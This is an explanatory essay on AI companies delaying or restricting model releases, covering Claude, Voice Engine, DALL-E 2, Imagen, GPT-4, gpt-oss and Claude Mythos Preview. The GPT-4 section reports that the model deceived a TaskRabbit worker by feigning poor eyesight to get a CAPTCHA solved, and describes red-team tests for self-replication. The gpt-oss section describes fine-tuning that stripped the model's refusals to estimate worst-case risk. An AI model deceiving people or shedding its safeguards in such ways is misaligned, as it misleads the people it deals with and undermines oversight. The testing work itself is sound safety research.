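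Claude might not have had the same effect as ChatGPT if it had launched first. OpenAI had Microsoft's backing and could offer ChatGPT free to millions of people. Anthropic was a little-known start-up that, by Brown's account, was not equipped to serve a large public. Character, the company that LaMDA's creators founded, also released chatbots in 2022, but Google did not declare an emergency over them. Google's demonstration of LaMDA in 2021 did not make its competitors rush to launch either. Google seems to have reacted more to ChatGPT's enormous popularity than to the discovery that such a chatbot was possible, and Anthropic might not have achieved that popularity.

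OpenAI apparently needed much less provocation than Google did. Four people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's Sam Altman sped up work on ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was building a chatbot. Their account appears in TelecomLive's *Anthropic vs OpenAI* and at greater length in Inside Retail. If a rumor was enough to make OpenAI launch within two weeks, an actual release of Claude would very likely have been enough too. Google and Microsoft would then have faced much the same situation, only earlier. Anthropic was therefore probably right that launching Claude would have sped up its competitors, even if Claude itself had attracted few users.

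### Did waiting prevent the race?

The same account also implies that keeping Claude private did not work. OpenAI had at one point considered launching its chat assistant in March 2023, together with GPT-4. Rumors of Anthropic's project reached Altman in mid-November, and ChatGPT came out at the end of that month. On this account, Anthropic's building a chatbot that others heard about helped bring the race forward by about three and a half months.

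Earlier reporting partly supports this. A February 2023 news story, republished by Khaleej Times, says OpenAI's staff learned in mid-November 2022 that they had two weeks to release a chatbot. Some were confused because GPT-4 was nearly ready and the company planned to launch it in early 2023. Willison's summary of the story says OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies, but it does not name Anthropic.

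Forbes gave another explanation that same month, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to work on more specialized tools. It returned to the chatbot in November, after those tools had failed to catch on inside the company and while image generators such as Stable Diffusion were attracting attention. The two explanations could both be true, since a company already reconsidering its chatbot would react quickly to a rumor. But on Forbes's account, OpenAI might have launched ChatGPT around that time even if Altman had never heard about Claude.

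Perrigo puts ChatGPT's launch about three months after Amodei's decision to wait. If Anthropic had launched Claude at the time of that decision and others had followed at once, the race would have started about three months earlier than it did. Amodei gives a similar estimate, saying that "probably the world gained a few months." However, the race may have started earlier than it would have if Anthropic had never built Claude.

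Holding Claude back could delay the race by some months but had little chance of preventing it. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, so a powerful new model would have reached the public by about March 2023 whatever Anthropic did.

Amodei has compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each do better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if both stayed silent. An AI company likewise gains by launching early whatever its rivals do, yet all of them may be worse off if they all hurry. One company's restraint does not remove the others' reason to launch, and it has even less effect if they do not know about it, because they cannot respond by waiting too. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision until March 2023, when the race was already under way.

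A delay of a few months could still be valuable if people used the time well. Anthropic spent it studying Claude, and it argues that some safety methods can only be developed on large models. Other companies and governments did not know they had been given extra time, so they had no particular reason to prepare. The delay may also have harmed safety. Perrigo writes that ChatGPT alerted regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years, so an earlier launch might have alerted them sooner. Amodei told TIME that waiting was probably right but "not totally clear-cut," which seems fair.

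### Did Anthropic have a product to sell?

Amodei's account suggests that Anthropic could have launched Claude in 2022 and chose not to. Brown's account is less flattering to the company. If Anthropic lacked the infrastructure to serve many users, it had a practical reason to wait, unrelated to safety. Its uncertainty about whether to make products at all also suggests that it was not ready to run a consumer business.

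However, a company could launch a chatbot in 2022 without a finished product, as OpenAI did. Its staff had about two weeks to get ChatGPT out, and Altman introduced it as an early demonstration with many limitations. Anthropic already had a chatbot that worked in Slack, so it could have opened a waiting list, sold access to a few companies or published a demonstration for a limited number of users. It launched Claude through a chat page and an API within four months of ChatGPT, so the missing infrastructure was not a lasting obstacle.

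Anthropic most likely had a model it could have demonstrated publicly, but not a service that could have handled ChatGPT's level of demand, so it probably gave up less by waiting than OpenAI went on to gain. It still had reason to worry about setting off a race, since even a small demonstration could have alarmed competitors.

Anthropic did not keep waiting for others to go first. Amodei called 2022 a "one-time overhang," meaning that a few companies could see how powerful the models were but the public could not yet. Amodei reasoned that Anthropic could release its own model once ChatGPT had started the race. A launch can still speed up an existing race, especially if the new model is better than anything already available. Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable model available to the public. By then the company had adopted a safety framework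 as a different kind of restraint.

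## Showing a tool but keeping it from the public: Voice Engine and image generators

Anthropic told the public almost nothing about Claude while holding it back. Other developers have published samples from a tool and described the misuse they feared, while letting only a few partners, or nobody, use it. OpenAI did this in 2024 with Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice. OpenAI and Google had done much the same with image generators in 2022.

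Publishing samples warns people about a technology before it becomes common, and partners can show how it works in practice. But samples advertise the developer's skill and show competitors what is possible, which is what Anthropic wanted to avoid with Claude. The approach also commits the developer to little. OpenAI said it would decide later "whether and how" to offer Voice Engine widely.

### What Voice Engine does

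Voice Engine takes a text and a 15-second recording of someone speaking, and reads the text aloud in a voice much like that person's. OpenAI trained it on recordings paired with transcripts, so it learned which sounds a speaker would most likely make for a given text. To imitate a new voice, it starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the result matches how that speaker would say the words. It needs no extra training for each speaker, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). A short clip from an online video could therefore be enough to copy someone's voice.

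OpenAI first developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and was selling its output well before most people had heard of it. The model powered ChatGPT's voice mode from September 2023 and a text-to-speech API from that November. Both offered only preset voices, which OpenAI made with professional actors. OpenAI was therefore withholding the model's ability to copy a voice from a customer's own recording, while the model itself was already in use.

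### A planned sale becomes a small preview

OpenAI announced Voice Engine on March 29, 2024, after scaling back a larger launch. Earlier that month, it had told reporters that up to 100 developers would get the tool through an application process. It instead limited access to about 10 developers after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and artists, according to The Japan Times (2024). TechCrunch later reported, citing a draft blog post, that OpenAI had planned to launch the tool on March 7 under the name Custom Voices.

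OpenAI had also prepared prices for Voice Engine. Engadget's *OpenAI says it can clone a voice from just 15 seconds* cites TechCrunch's finding that it would cost $15 per million characters, or about 162,500 words, with a higher-quality version at twice the price. These figures come from marketing documents, so OpenAI might still have changed them. ElevenLabs, a start-up that already sold voice cloning, charged $11 per 100,000 characters, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*, which is roughly seven times the lower of OpenAI's two prices.

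These preparations make the safety explanation more believable, because OpenAI gave up sales it had been getting ready to make. A shortage of computing power is an unlikely explanation, since OpenAI called Voice Engine a small model and was already running it for ChatGPT. Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity is harder to rule out. Actors had recently been on strike, partly over AI, and a fake recording of a politician made with OpenAI's tool would have embarrassed the company as well as harming voters.

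### The partners and their rules

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes five partners:

- Age of Learning, an education company, used the tool for recorded lessons and spoken replies to students.
- HeyGen, which makes digital avatars for businesses, translated videos while keeping the speaker's own voice.
- Dimagi gave community health workers spoken feedback in languages such as Swahili.
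- Livox offered more natural voices to people who communicate through a device because they cannot speak.
- Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumor, using audio from a school project.

The partners had to get explicit, informed consent from each speaker and tell listeners that the voice came from AI. They could not impersonate anyone without permission or let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio with a hidden signal that helps trace its origin, and monitored how partners used the tool.

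OpenAI's limited test of Voice Engine was a good way to discover beneficial uses, but it could not measure misuse well because OpenAI had chosen partners it trusted. The company published no figures on attempted misuse or on how often its safeguards worked. A commentator for GZERO Media argued that nobody needed a limited test to understand the risks, since criminals were already imitating children to get money from their parents.

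### The election, and what OpenAI asked of others

OpenAI said that the risks of imitating real people were "especially top of mind in an election year." In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters had received calls in which a fake version of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Authorities were still investigating the calls when OpenAI announced its tool (Fortune, 2024). A political consultant had paid Paul Carpenter, a magician, to make the recording. Carpenter used software from ElevenLabs, and he told NBC News that the recording took less than 20 minutes and cost $1 to make.

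OpenAI named two safeguards that it thought any widely available voice-cloning service should have. The service should check that the original speaker knowingly agreed, and it should have a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. OpenAI also encouraged four changes that depended largely on others:

- banks should stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity
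- policymakers should explore ways to protect people's voices
- the public should learn that AI can produce deceptive recordings
- developers should speed up work on tracing where audio and video come from

OpenAI did not say that it would release Voice Engine once these changes had happened, or how anyone would judge that they had, so outsiders could not use the list to predict a release. The wait also outlasted the November 2024 election, so the election was not the whole reason for it. BGR reported that Voice Engine was still open only to a small group of partners more than a year after the announcement.

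### OpenAI now sells voice cloning to approved customers

In early 2025 OpenAI said it was exploring ways for developers to bring their own voices, according to Neowin. That December it announced "broader access" to Custom Voices, reportedly the name it had first planned for Voice Engine. OpenAI limited the product to eligible customers "to ensure safe use," according to *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025). Custom voices were still restricted when OpenAI put its conversational voice model GPT-Live-1 in the API on September 10, 2026. Any developer could use the model for five cents a minute, but had to contact sales to ask for a custom voice, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

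To copy a voice, an approved customer must upload two recordings of the same speaker. In one, the speaker reads a set sentence agreeing to let OpenAI copy the voice. The other is a sample of up to 60 seconds. Each organization can create at most 20 voices this way. All API customers can create a voice from a written description, such as "a warm adult voice," but OpenAI tells them not to request an imitation of a named person.

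Custom Voices works with newer models, so Voice Engine itself may never get a general release. But OpenAI now sells the voice cloning it withheld in 2024, with the consent check it had called for. Its customer guide does not mention a no-go list. OpenAI approves each customer, which may partly replace such a list, since a known business with a contract has more to lose from misuse than an anonymous user.

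### Microsoft, Meta and the companies that did not wait

Microsoft and Meta had withheld similar tools in 2023. Microsoft's researchers published a paper and samples from VALL-E that January but did not release the model. They warned that people could use it to impersonate a speaker or fool voice identification. In June Meta published a paper and samples from Voicebox, and said it was keeping the model and code private because of the potential for misuse. Meta released the weights of other speech models around that time, so it probably didn't withhold Voicebox out of a general preference for secrecy.

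ElevenLabs opened a public test of its voice-cloning service in the same month that Microsoft described VALL-E. Within weeks, anonymous users had used it to imitate celebrities reading hateful texts, and the company restricted cloning to paying customers. Several other start-ups were selling the technology by the time OpenAI announced Voice Engine.

The largest AI companies have since followed. The table compares what they showed with what they later sold.

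| Tool | Shown or launched | Recording needed | Who can copy a voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E (Microsoft) | January 2023 | 3 seconds | Microsoft's researchers |
| Voicebox (Meta) | June 2023 | 2 seconds | Meta's researchers |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | March 2024 | 15 seconds | About 10 partners at first |
| Custom Voices (OpenAI) | Broader access in December 2025 | Up to 60 seconds | Customers OpenAI approves |
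| Custom Voices (xAI) | May 2026 | About a minute | API customers, for their own voices |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS (Google) | September 2026 | 30 seconds | Developers outside Europe, with the speaker's consent |

The recording times do not rank the tools by quality, because a longer sample may produce a better copy.

To clone a voice, xAI requires the speaker to read a passphrase, then checks that the same person made the longer recording. According to xAI's *Custom Voices*, this prevents customers from cloning someone else or using an old recording. *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's tool copies a voice only after a consent check, and *Gemini 3.8* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Google excluded Europe from the feature. Microsoft also sells a "personal voice" service that requires a recorded statement of consent, but it has not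 released VALL-E.

Consent checks can fail. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* points out that some systems can copy a voice from a single sentence, so a recording of a person's consent is enough to make a clone. It recommends accepting only speech that comes directly from a microphone, but OpenAI publishes its consent sentences and accepts uploaded recordings of them. A dishonest customer could in principle use another company's tool to fake both the consent recording and the voice sample, and the two would match. OpenAI's approval of customers is therefore an important second barrier.

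### What is known about voice-cloning fraud

Criminals were using imitation voices before any of these tools appeared. In 2019 the head of a British energy company sent about €220,000 to fraudsters after a call that seemed to come from the boss of its German parent company. The firm's insurer said the callers had used AI, though nobody published a recording to prove it. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video meeting in which the other participants' faces and voices were faked. In May 2025 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned that people were impersonating senior US officials in AI-generated voice messages.

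There is no reliable total for AI voice scams. The US Federal Trade Commission recorded $2.95 billion in reported losses to impostors in 2024, but this includes scams by email, text message and ordinary phone call. Victims often cannot tell whether a caller used AI or was a skilled impersonator on a poor connection. In a 2023 survey of 7,000 people by the security company McAfee, a quarter said that they or someone they knew had experienced an AI voice scam. McAfee sells protection against fraud, and respondents judged for themselves whether AI was involved, so the true share could be much lower.

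The cases prove that the danger OpenAI described was real, but they cannot show how much fraud its refusal prevented, because criminals had other tools. In 2025 the nonprofit Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products and found that four, including ElevenLabs, had no meaningful safeguard against copying a person's voice without consent. With all four, its testers could clone a voice from publicly available audio.

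### Image generators: the same approach two years earlier

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on April 6, 2022. The company feared people would use it to make deceptive, violent or sexual images, so at first it gave access only to a small group of artists, researchers and other trusted users. Everyone else could join a waiting list. OpenAI had also removed many explicit images from the training data, blocked some requests, and told early users not to share realistic faces.

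Unlike the Voice Engine preview, the DALL·E 2 preview grew steadily, and OpenAI published figures on its use. By May users had made over 3 million images. Automated filters and other users had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. OpenAI then began admitting up to 1,000 people a week. In July it started inviting a million people from the waiting list, and on September 28 it removed the list. The low rate of violations supported expanding access, although early users had reason to behave well because they could lose theirs.

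Google announced its own generator, Imagen, in May 2022 but gave outsiders no access, releasing neither the code nor a public demonstration. It withheld them because its researchers worried about misuse and about the training data, part of which came from a web collection known to contain pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Early tests also suggested that Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and to match jobs to Western gender stereotypes.

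Stable Diffusion's weights became public that August. People could run the model on a good home computer, and those who knew a little programming could switch off its safety filter. After that, OpenAI and Google could no longer stop people from getting convincing AI images to misuse.

OpenAI dropped its waiting list about five weeks later. It credited better safeguards, and it had been expanding access since May, so Stable Diffusion cannot explain the whole decision. Competition probably affected the timing, since users could now get a free alternative immediately. Google moved more slowly, offering a very restricted Imagen demonstration in November and putting later versions into products in 2023. It was concerned partly about Imagen's own biases, which a rival's release did not fix.

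### Does waiting still help after a rival releases the same thing?

The argument against waiting is that someone who wants to fake a voice or a picture will use whichever tool is available. Once a rival offers one, a developer that still withholds its own mostly disappoints honest customers, such as patients who have lost their speech, and loses revenue to competitors. Gokaslan and Cohen had made a similar argument when they published their copy of GPT-2.

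This argument is strongest when the rival's tool is equally good, cheap and easy to use, and has no better safeguards. Voice cloning in 2024 came close to this. OpenAI planned to charge much less, but the difference would hardly have mattered to a fraudster who might take thousands of dollars from one victim. At the prices quoted above, a 150-word message would have cost about a cent and a half from OpenAI and ten cents from ElevenLabs. Ease of use mattered more, because ChatGPT had a far larger audience than any voice start-up, and a cloning button there could have tempted many people who would never have looked for a specialist service. According to Clark, misuse of text generators had spread this way.

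The argument is also a better reason to end a waiting list than to remove safeguards. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images online, found nearly 3,000 illegal AI-generated images on a single forum in one month of 2023. It reported that offenders were using open-source software on their own computers, where no company could block a request. Stable Diffusion had made this possible regardless of what OpenAI did. But OpenAI's filters could still stop its own easier-to-use service from producing more such images, so the company had good reason to keep them after it abandoned the waiting list.

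OpenAI, Google and xAI all added consent checks when they eventually sold voice cloning, even though less careful services had been available for years. The least cautious company therefore did not entirely set the standard for the others, as it would in effect if every developer treated a rival's release as permission. It is unclear whether OpenAI's warning influenced Google and xAI, which also had laws and their own reputations to consider.

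Waiting can also give other people time to prepare, though this works only if they act. OpenAI showed Voice Engine partly for this reason. In July 2025, sixteen months after OpenAI asked banks to stop using voices to verify customers' identity, Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted voiceprints. OpenAI announced broader access to Custom Voices five months later.

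## Postponing a launch for more tests: GPT-4 and OpenAI's open-weight model

Even if banks and other outsiders waste the time a delay gives them, a developer can use it to examine and change its model. OpenAI gave this as a reason for waiting about seven months before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. It gave a similar reason when it postponed its open-weight model in July 2025, but not when it had postponed the model in June.

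### What a delay can buy

Developers often ask outside experts to act as attackers and try to get dangerous answers or actions out of a model, a practice called *red teaming*. A chemist, for example, can tell whether the model's instructions for making a poison would work, which most of the developer's staff could not. OpenAI has used outside testers for its frontier models since DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

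The developer can then train the model further, rewarding it for refusing the requests that produced bad answers. Each round of training can create new faults, so testers need to repeat their work. This training also changes the model's responses more than its knowledge. Someone who has the weights can remove the refusals with more training, so this remedy works much better for a hosted model.

Finally, a safety board can review the results and decide whether they justify a launch. This helps only if the board can refuse and nobody releases the model without asking it.

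### GPT-4: seven months between training and launch

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it on March 14, 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which contains the model's system card, describes six months of safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. OpenAI had not announced a launch date, so the public learned about the wait only after the launch.

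OpenAI began recruiting experts that August and eventually worked with more than 50, in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and disinformation. The experts tested early versions of the model, including one that followed instructions but had few safeguards. That version explained how to launder money and how to make a dangerous chemical with kitchen supplies. One tester connected GPT-4 to chemical databases and a supplier's catalog, and it found compounds for sale that resembled a leukemia drug. OpenAI warned that people could use the same method to find substitutes for dangerous compounds.

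The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and gather money and other resources on its own, and found that it could not. But in one exercise, GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by pretending to have poor eyesight. The center had no access to the final version, which was better at solving problems, and could not train the model further, so its finding applied only partly to the model OpenAI released.

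OpenAI used the experts' findings to retrain the model. It paid people to rank answers, and it had GPT-4 itself grade responses against written criteria, such as whether a reply was a refusal or contained harmful content. It then used good grades as rewards in training. The delay also gave OpenAI time to collect answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as untrue and use them to train GPT-4 to invent fewer facts.

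The launch version refused to help with the chemical or the money laundering. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. That figure doesn't measure what the delay achieved, because it compares GPT-4 with an older model rather than with GPT-4 before the safety work. TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions, offers a closer comparison. GPT-4's accuracy rose from about 30% in an earlier version to about 60% at launch. Some safeguards were still weak. When testers asked the launch version for an antisemitic message that Twitter would not take down, it wrote a toned-down one.

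The same work also made GPT-4 a better product, since a more accurate and less evasive chatbot is both safer and easier to sell. The early version refused to say where to buy cheap cigarettes, for instance, and OpenAI trained the model to refuse fewer harmless requests. The changes show that OpenAI did substantial safety work in those months, but not how long it would have spent improving the model anyway.

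OpenAI also said it worried that launching GPT-4 might speed up an AI race and lower safety standards, a concern similar to Anthropic's reason for holding back Claude. It asked forecasters with good track records how to reduce this risk. They predicted that a quieter launch would help, as would waiting another six months, which OpenAI did not do.

Even so, GPT-4 had an unusually long testing period. OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o's safety in 2024, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Fortune (2024).

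### Microsoft's early use of GPT-4

Some people were using GPT-4 before OpenAI had finished preparing it. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had access to the model for its own products. The two companies had agreed that once a model reached certain levels of ability, a joint Deployment Safety Board would review it before its first release. Microsoft says the companies established the board's processes in 2021 and used them for GPT-4.

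In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had been told that Microsoft skipped this review. By his account, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. The board later learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely, but did not stop a wider release. Microsoft disputed the claims in a response carried by the NZ Herald, saying the tests had used no OpenAI models. After looking into the matter further, it confirmed Kokotajlo's account.

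Fortune (2023) also reported in February that users in India appeared to have encountered the strange chatbot months earlier. The New Yorker reported in an April 2026 investigation that OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

Business Today (2023) reported that OpenAI also warned Microsoft not to rush GPT-4 into Bing. Microsoft launched Bing's chatbot about a month before OpenAI released GPT-4, and soon had to restrict the chatbot.

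OpenAI's testing improved the version that most people later used, but the delay did not protect the people in the Indian test, who did not know they were using an unreleased model. The joint board could not enforce a delay against a company that already had the model and did not ask for approval.

### The open-weight model: two delays for different reasons

On March 31, 2025, Altman promised to publish the weights of a reasoning model within the year, ActuIA reported. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI originally planned to release its model in June.

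In June, Altman postponed the model until later in the summer, citing "something unexpected and quite amazing," as quoted in Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025). He never explained what this was, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. His stated reason concerned a research result, which suggests that OpenAI wanted to improve the model and gives no grounds for counting the delay as a safety measure.

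On July 11, with the launch planned for the following week, Altman postponed the model again, this time citing safety. He said OpenAI needed to run more tests and review "high-risk areas," and that he did not know how long this would take. He did not name the areas or say whether a test had found a problem. Aidan Clark, who led the research, called the model "phenomenal" but added, "This one can't be deprecated," meaning that OpenAI could not withdraw it later. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported both statements.

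OpenAI released the model on August 5 as gpt-oss, in two sizes, as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*. The July delay therefore lasted about three weeks. The larger version, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion parameters but can run on a single data-center chip. The smaller one can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

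Developers often test an open-weight model by checking whether it refuses harmful requests, but a determined attacker can retrain the model to stop refusing. OpenAI therefore tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that a capable attacker could make. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which OpenAI published alongside the model.

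OpenAI's researchers wanted to know how capable the open-weight model could become in biology and hacking, and how far it would exceed existing models. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. To make it more capable in biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it expert material, including laboratory instructions with deliberate mistakes to find. To make it better at hacking, they trained it on 264 *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They did not release the retrained models.

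They compared the results with OpenAI's o3 and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its High threshold in both areas. An open-weight model that reached High would have been very difficult to release, because an attacker could train away the safeguards that OpenAI's rules require at that level. OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT agent as High in biology at the time, but it hosted that product itself and could monitor its use.

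### Results in biology and hacking

The retrained model was good at answering written questions about biology but worse at diagnosing failed experiments. The table shows its results on the study's four main biology tests.

| Test | Compared with human experts | Compared with the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating a biological threat | Above the experts' score of about 20% | No clear difference |
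| Multiple-choice questions on specialists' unwritten know-how | Below the experts' combined answer (80%) | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory instructions | Below the median expert (42%) | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory instructions | Below a strong expert (36.4%) | Clearly better than all three |

The retrained model beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice test and did worse on the others. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average the model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

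Attackers would gain less from retraining the model for hacking. Extra training raised its score on professional-level challenges only slightly, which could be due to chance, and left it below o3. The researchers also tested models on five simulated computer networks, and none completed an attack on any of them without help. They estimated that the retrained model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably expose an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

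The hacking version mostly failed because it managed time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon. These are weaknesses in general ability that a stronger general-purpose model might overcome without special training in hacking, so the result is weak evidence about later models.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues report that the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

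### What outside reviewers changed

OpenAI gave an early draft of the study and unpublished details of its methods to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. The reviewers could also question the people who wrote the study for an hour. OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

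In response, OpenAI added training material on faulty laboratory instructions, updated an old virology test and tried a stronger setup for the hacking model. It also added the test on unpublished instructions, for which scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves and introduced mistakes for the models to find. The procedures were not online, so a model could not have memorized them or looked them up.

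On this new test, both the original gpt-oss and the retrained version clearly beat the other open-weight models, which was the least reassuring comparison in the study. OpenAI could still argue that gpt-oss fell short of a strong human expert, but the result weakens the claim that the model added almost nothing to what was already available.

OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. The reviewers wanted every test to let models make several attempts and choose the best one. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain. The reviewers also suggested dropping the test on published instructions from the risk threshold because it imperfectly represented real laboratory work. OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left a major gap. The third recommendation was to compare open and closed models differently when some refuse to answer. OpenAI replied that closed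 models rarely refused the harmless questions in most of its tests, so the new comparison would reveal little.

The review improved the tests and how OpenAI reported them, but OpenAI lists no resulting change to the released model. The work on gpt-oss mainly helped the company decide whether to release it, whereas OpenAI used the experts' findings on GPT-4 to train that model further.

### How far the tests support the release

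The study gives good evidence that gpt-oss would not have made a much better biological or hacking assistant than o3, at least with the methods OpenAI tried. OpenAI used its own advanced training methods, which few attackers could match. The study probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over the Chinese models, because OpenAI gave gpt-oss advantages they lacked, such as extra training and, in most comparisons, a web browser.

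OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are weaker evidence about what a real attacker could achieve. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help for novices, but no novices took part. The tests used mostly harmless questions in place of the steps in making a weapon. The researchers acknowledge that someone with more data or better tools might also get more capability out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. They tested a nearly finished version of the larger model and expected the final one to be about as capable.

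OpenAI had tried to limit the model's biological knowledge by cutting some of the relevant training material roughly in half. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that cut, did about as well on biology tests, so the cut seems to have given little protection. For the same reason, attackers might gain little by adding the missing material back.

The researchers did not build worst-case versions of gpt-oss for fraud, propaganda or automated AI research. They judged it far from the High threshold for AI research and thought a little extra training would not change that.

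Judging a model by what it adds to others' releases has the same weakness as comparing each version of GPT-2 only with the previous one. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach High or Critical without any single large jump, and recommend considering the total risk as well. Because the release is permanent, a conclusion based on August 2025 methods also has to hold up against methods attackers develop later.

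### Did Kimi K2 cause the July delay?

Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K2 in the same week that Altman announced the July delay, Particle.news reported. This suggests a rival explanation, that OpenAI saw a strong open-weight competitor and took extra time to improve its own model. OpenAI had already delayed the model in June over a research result, so a second delay for quality would fit its earlier behavior. Altman's vague reference to high-risk areas does not rule out this explanation.

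The order of the tests suggests that OpenAI did not use the delay to greatly improve the model. Wallace and colleagues write that SecureBio had finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out. The worst-case study used a nearly final version of gpt-oss, with abilities similar to those of the released version, so OpenAI seems to have had an almost finished model before its competitor appeared. OpenAI may still have made small improvements, or delayed the launch to avoid an unfavorable comparison during Kimi K2's launch week.

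OpenAI also continued its safety tests after Kimi K2 came out. It at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking partway through. It could not have tested the added models before they were available, so at least some of the work probably took place during the delay. However, OpenAI did not publish the dates of its tests, and it could have run them while delaying for another reason.

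Kimi K2 may have made the release of gpt-oss easier to justify. SecureBio had found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1, then the strongest open-weight model available for comparison. OpenAI later found that Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking were competitive with the retrained model in biology. The company could then argue that gpt-oss would not greatly increase the dangerous abilities already available to the public, partly because other developers had released more capable models while it was testing.

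Safety testing is therefore the best-supported explanation for the July delay, though OpenAI has not shown that it needed the full three weeks for testing. The June delay accounts for the rest of the wait, and OpenAI has published nothing connecting that delay to safety.

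## Restricting a model for its hacking ability: Claude Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because the model remained mediocre at hacking even after special training. Eight months later, on April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at hacking. Anthropic attributed this ability to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. The company said it would not offer the model to the public, and it limited access to organizations that would use it to find and repair flaws in important software.

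A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets an attacker break into or disrupt a system, and an *exploit* is code that takes advantage of one. Attackers especially value *zero-days*, vulnerabilities that the software's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed. Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because the model could find zero-days and write exploits for them with almost no human help. This ability could help defenders repair software, but also help criminals and hostile governments attack it.

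Anthropic made this decision itself. In June the US government took Anthropic's next two models offline for almost three weeks and then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

### From internal use to a limited launch

Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. The company worried that the model might damage its internal systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use a new model widely. Mythos Preview passed, and internal use began on February 24, 2026.

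The public learned about the model in March, when Anthropic accidentally exposed an unpublished blog post through a misconfigured website system. In the draft, written before it announced the restriction, Anthropic warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit vulnerabilities much faster than defenders could respond, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

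Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

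Partners could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, such as scanning their own code or testing their defenses by attacking them. They agreed to share their findings with one another where they could. Anthropic subsidized their use of the model and promised a public report within 90 days.

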